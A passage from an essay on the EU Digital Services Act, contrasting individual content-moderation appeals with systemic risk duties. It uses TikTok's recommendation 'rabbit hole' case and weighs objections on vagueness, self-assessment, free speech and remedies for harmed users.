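| Remedy | The platform restores the post, lifts the restriction or pays damages | The company changes its design, makes binding commitments or pays a fine |
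| Typical failure | Every decision is correct, but the overall pattern does harm | The average looks acceptable, but some people suffer an uncorrected wrong |

An appeal and a systemic case about the same feed can have different outcomes because they are judged by different standards, shown in the second row. The Commission could accept that a moderator was right to reject all 60 of the teenager's reports and still find that the platform failed to examine why she received so many dieting videos.

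### Objections to systemic duties

One complaint about Articles 34 and 35 is that they are too vague. A company can't tell from the phrase "serious negative consequences" to well-being whether 20 dieting videos in 200 are acceptable, or 60. Regulators have done little to clarify this. The law requires the European Board for Digital Services to include best practices for reducing risks in its annual report, but the Board has published two editions without calling any practice "best" or even "good". It also says that nothing in the latest edition is guidance on how to comply.

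The usual argument against a fixed number is that it would soon be out of date and easy to get around. Lawmakers in 2022 could not have chosen a sensible limit for every subject on every platform. That justifies a flexible law, but companies should still be able to learn the standard before they are accused of breaking it. The Commission can issue guidelines on specific risks, and it could require each company to publish and defend its own limits.

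More specific rules also have weaknesses. Taken literally, the proposed ban on relying "solely" on engagement for children's recommendations would allow a system in which engagement makes up 99% of the score and survey answers 1%.

Another objection is that companies grade themselves. In its report, TikTok puts extended use, repeated exposure, social comparison and dangerous challenges into one category, and rates the risk for the whole category as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Isola found that TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on the removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that break no rule. Isola also criticises TikTok for reporting how many people use its controls rather than whether the controls help.

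This is a serious flaw, but self-assessment is only the first check. Auditors, researchers and the Commission can all test what a company has written. TikTok's report was useful to the Commission even though its ratings were doubtful, because it showed that the company knew about some of the risks. Other companies may respond by writing down less. *Regulating high-reach AI* argues that the effect of the DSA's transparency rules depends on the bodies that oversee them, and the TikTok case supports this. The reports were public, but challenging them took an investigation of more than two and a half years.

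The free speech objection is harder to dismiss because the rabbit-hole case concerns lawful videos, and a company facing a large fine may suppress anything that looks sad. PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* notes that the US government has criticised the EU's enforcement against technology companies as censorship. Commission officials answer that the case is not about removing content. But as Gillespie argued, reducing a post's reach is also moderation, and a person who talks about living with depression could lose viewers who found her videos comforting.

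The size of this danger depends on the remedy. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, or limited repetition on every subject equally, it would not have to decide which subjects are harmful. If it limited only videos about sadness, it would need a classifier for sadness, which would sometimes fail to distinguish despair from advice on recovery. The general measures are safer for speech, though they would also affect a user who happily watches only football. Article 35's requirement to consider fundamental rights gives companies and regulators a reason to prefer general measures when they work.

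Finally, systemic duties may do nothing for a person who has already suffered harm. A girl who was 15 when the Commission opened its TikTok case would now be 17 or 18, and she would receive none of any fine. The DSA lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach, but she would have to prove that the feed harmed her, the same difficulty plaintiffs face in American courts. A final decision against TikTok could help her show that the company broke the law, but not that the breach made her ill. The best argument for systemic duties is that they can protect other girls, including those who would never complain.

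### Why neither can replace the other

Appeals could not have made the teenager's feed less repetitive or revealed the 3% loss of reach, no matter how fast or accurate they were or how much money went to moderators and dispute bodies.

Duties covering the ranking system as a whole would not have restored the Czech photographer's picture or told Danny Mekić why X had hidden his account. But Mekić's lawsuit did not require X to fix the software that had misclassified his post.

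Fixing a ranking system can also create individual disputes. Suppose TikTok responds to the Commission by limiting dieting videos, and its classifier mistakes a nurse's videos about diabetes for weight-loss advice. The nurse loses half her audience, even though the average teenager's feed improves. She needs an explanation and a way to correct the label. If TikTok treats the limit as ordinary ranking, it may argue that Article 17 gives her neither. A regulator that demands changes to a feed should also ask how the company will notify people whose posts it labels and handle their appeals.
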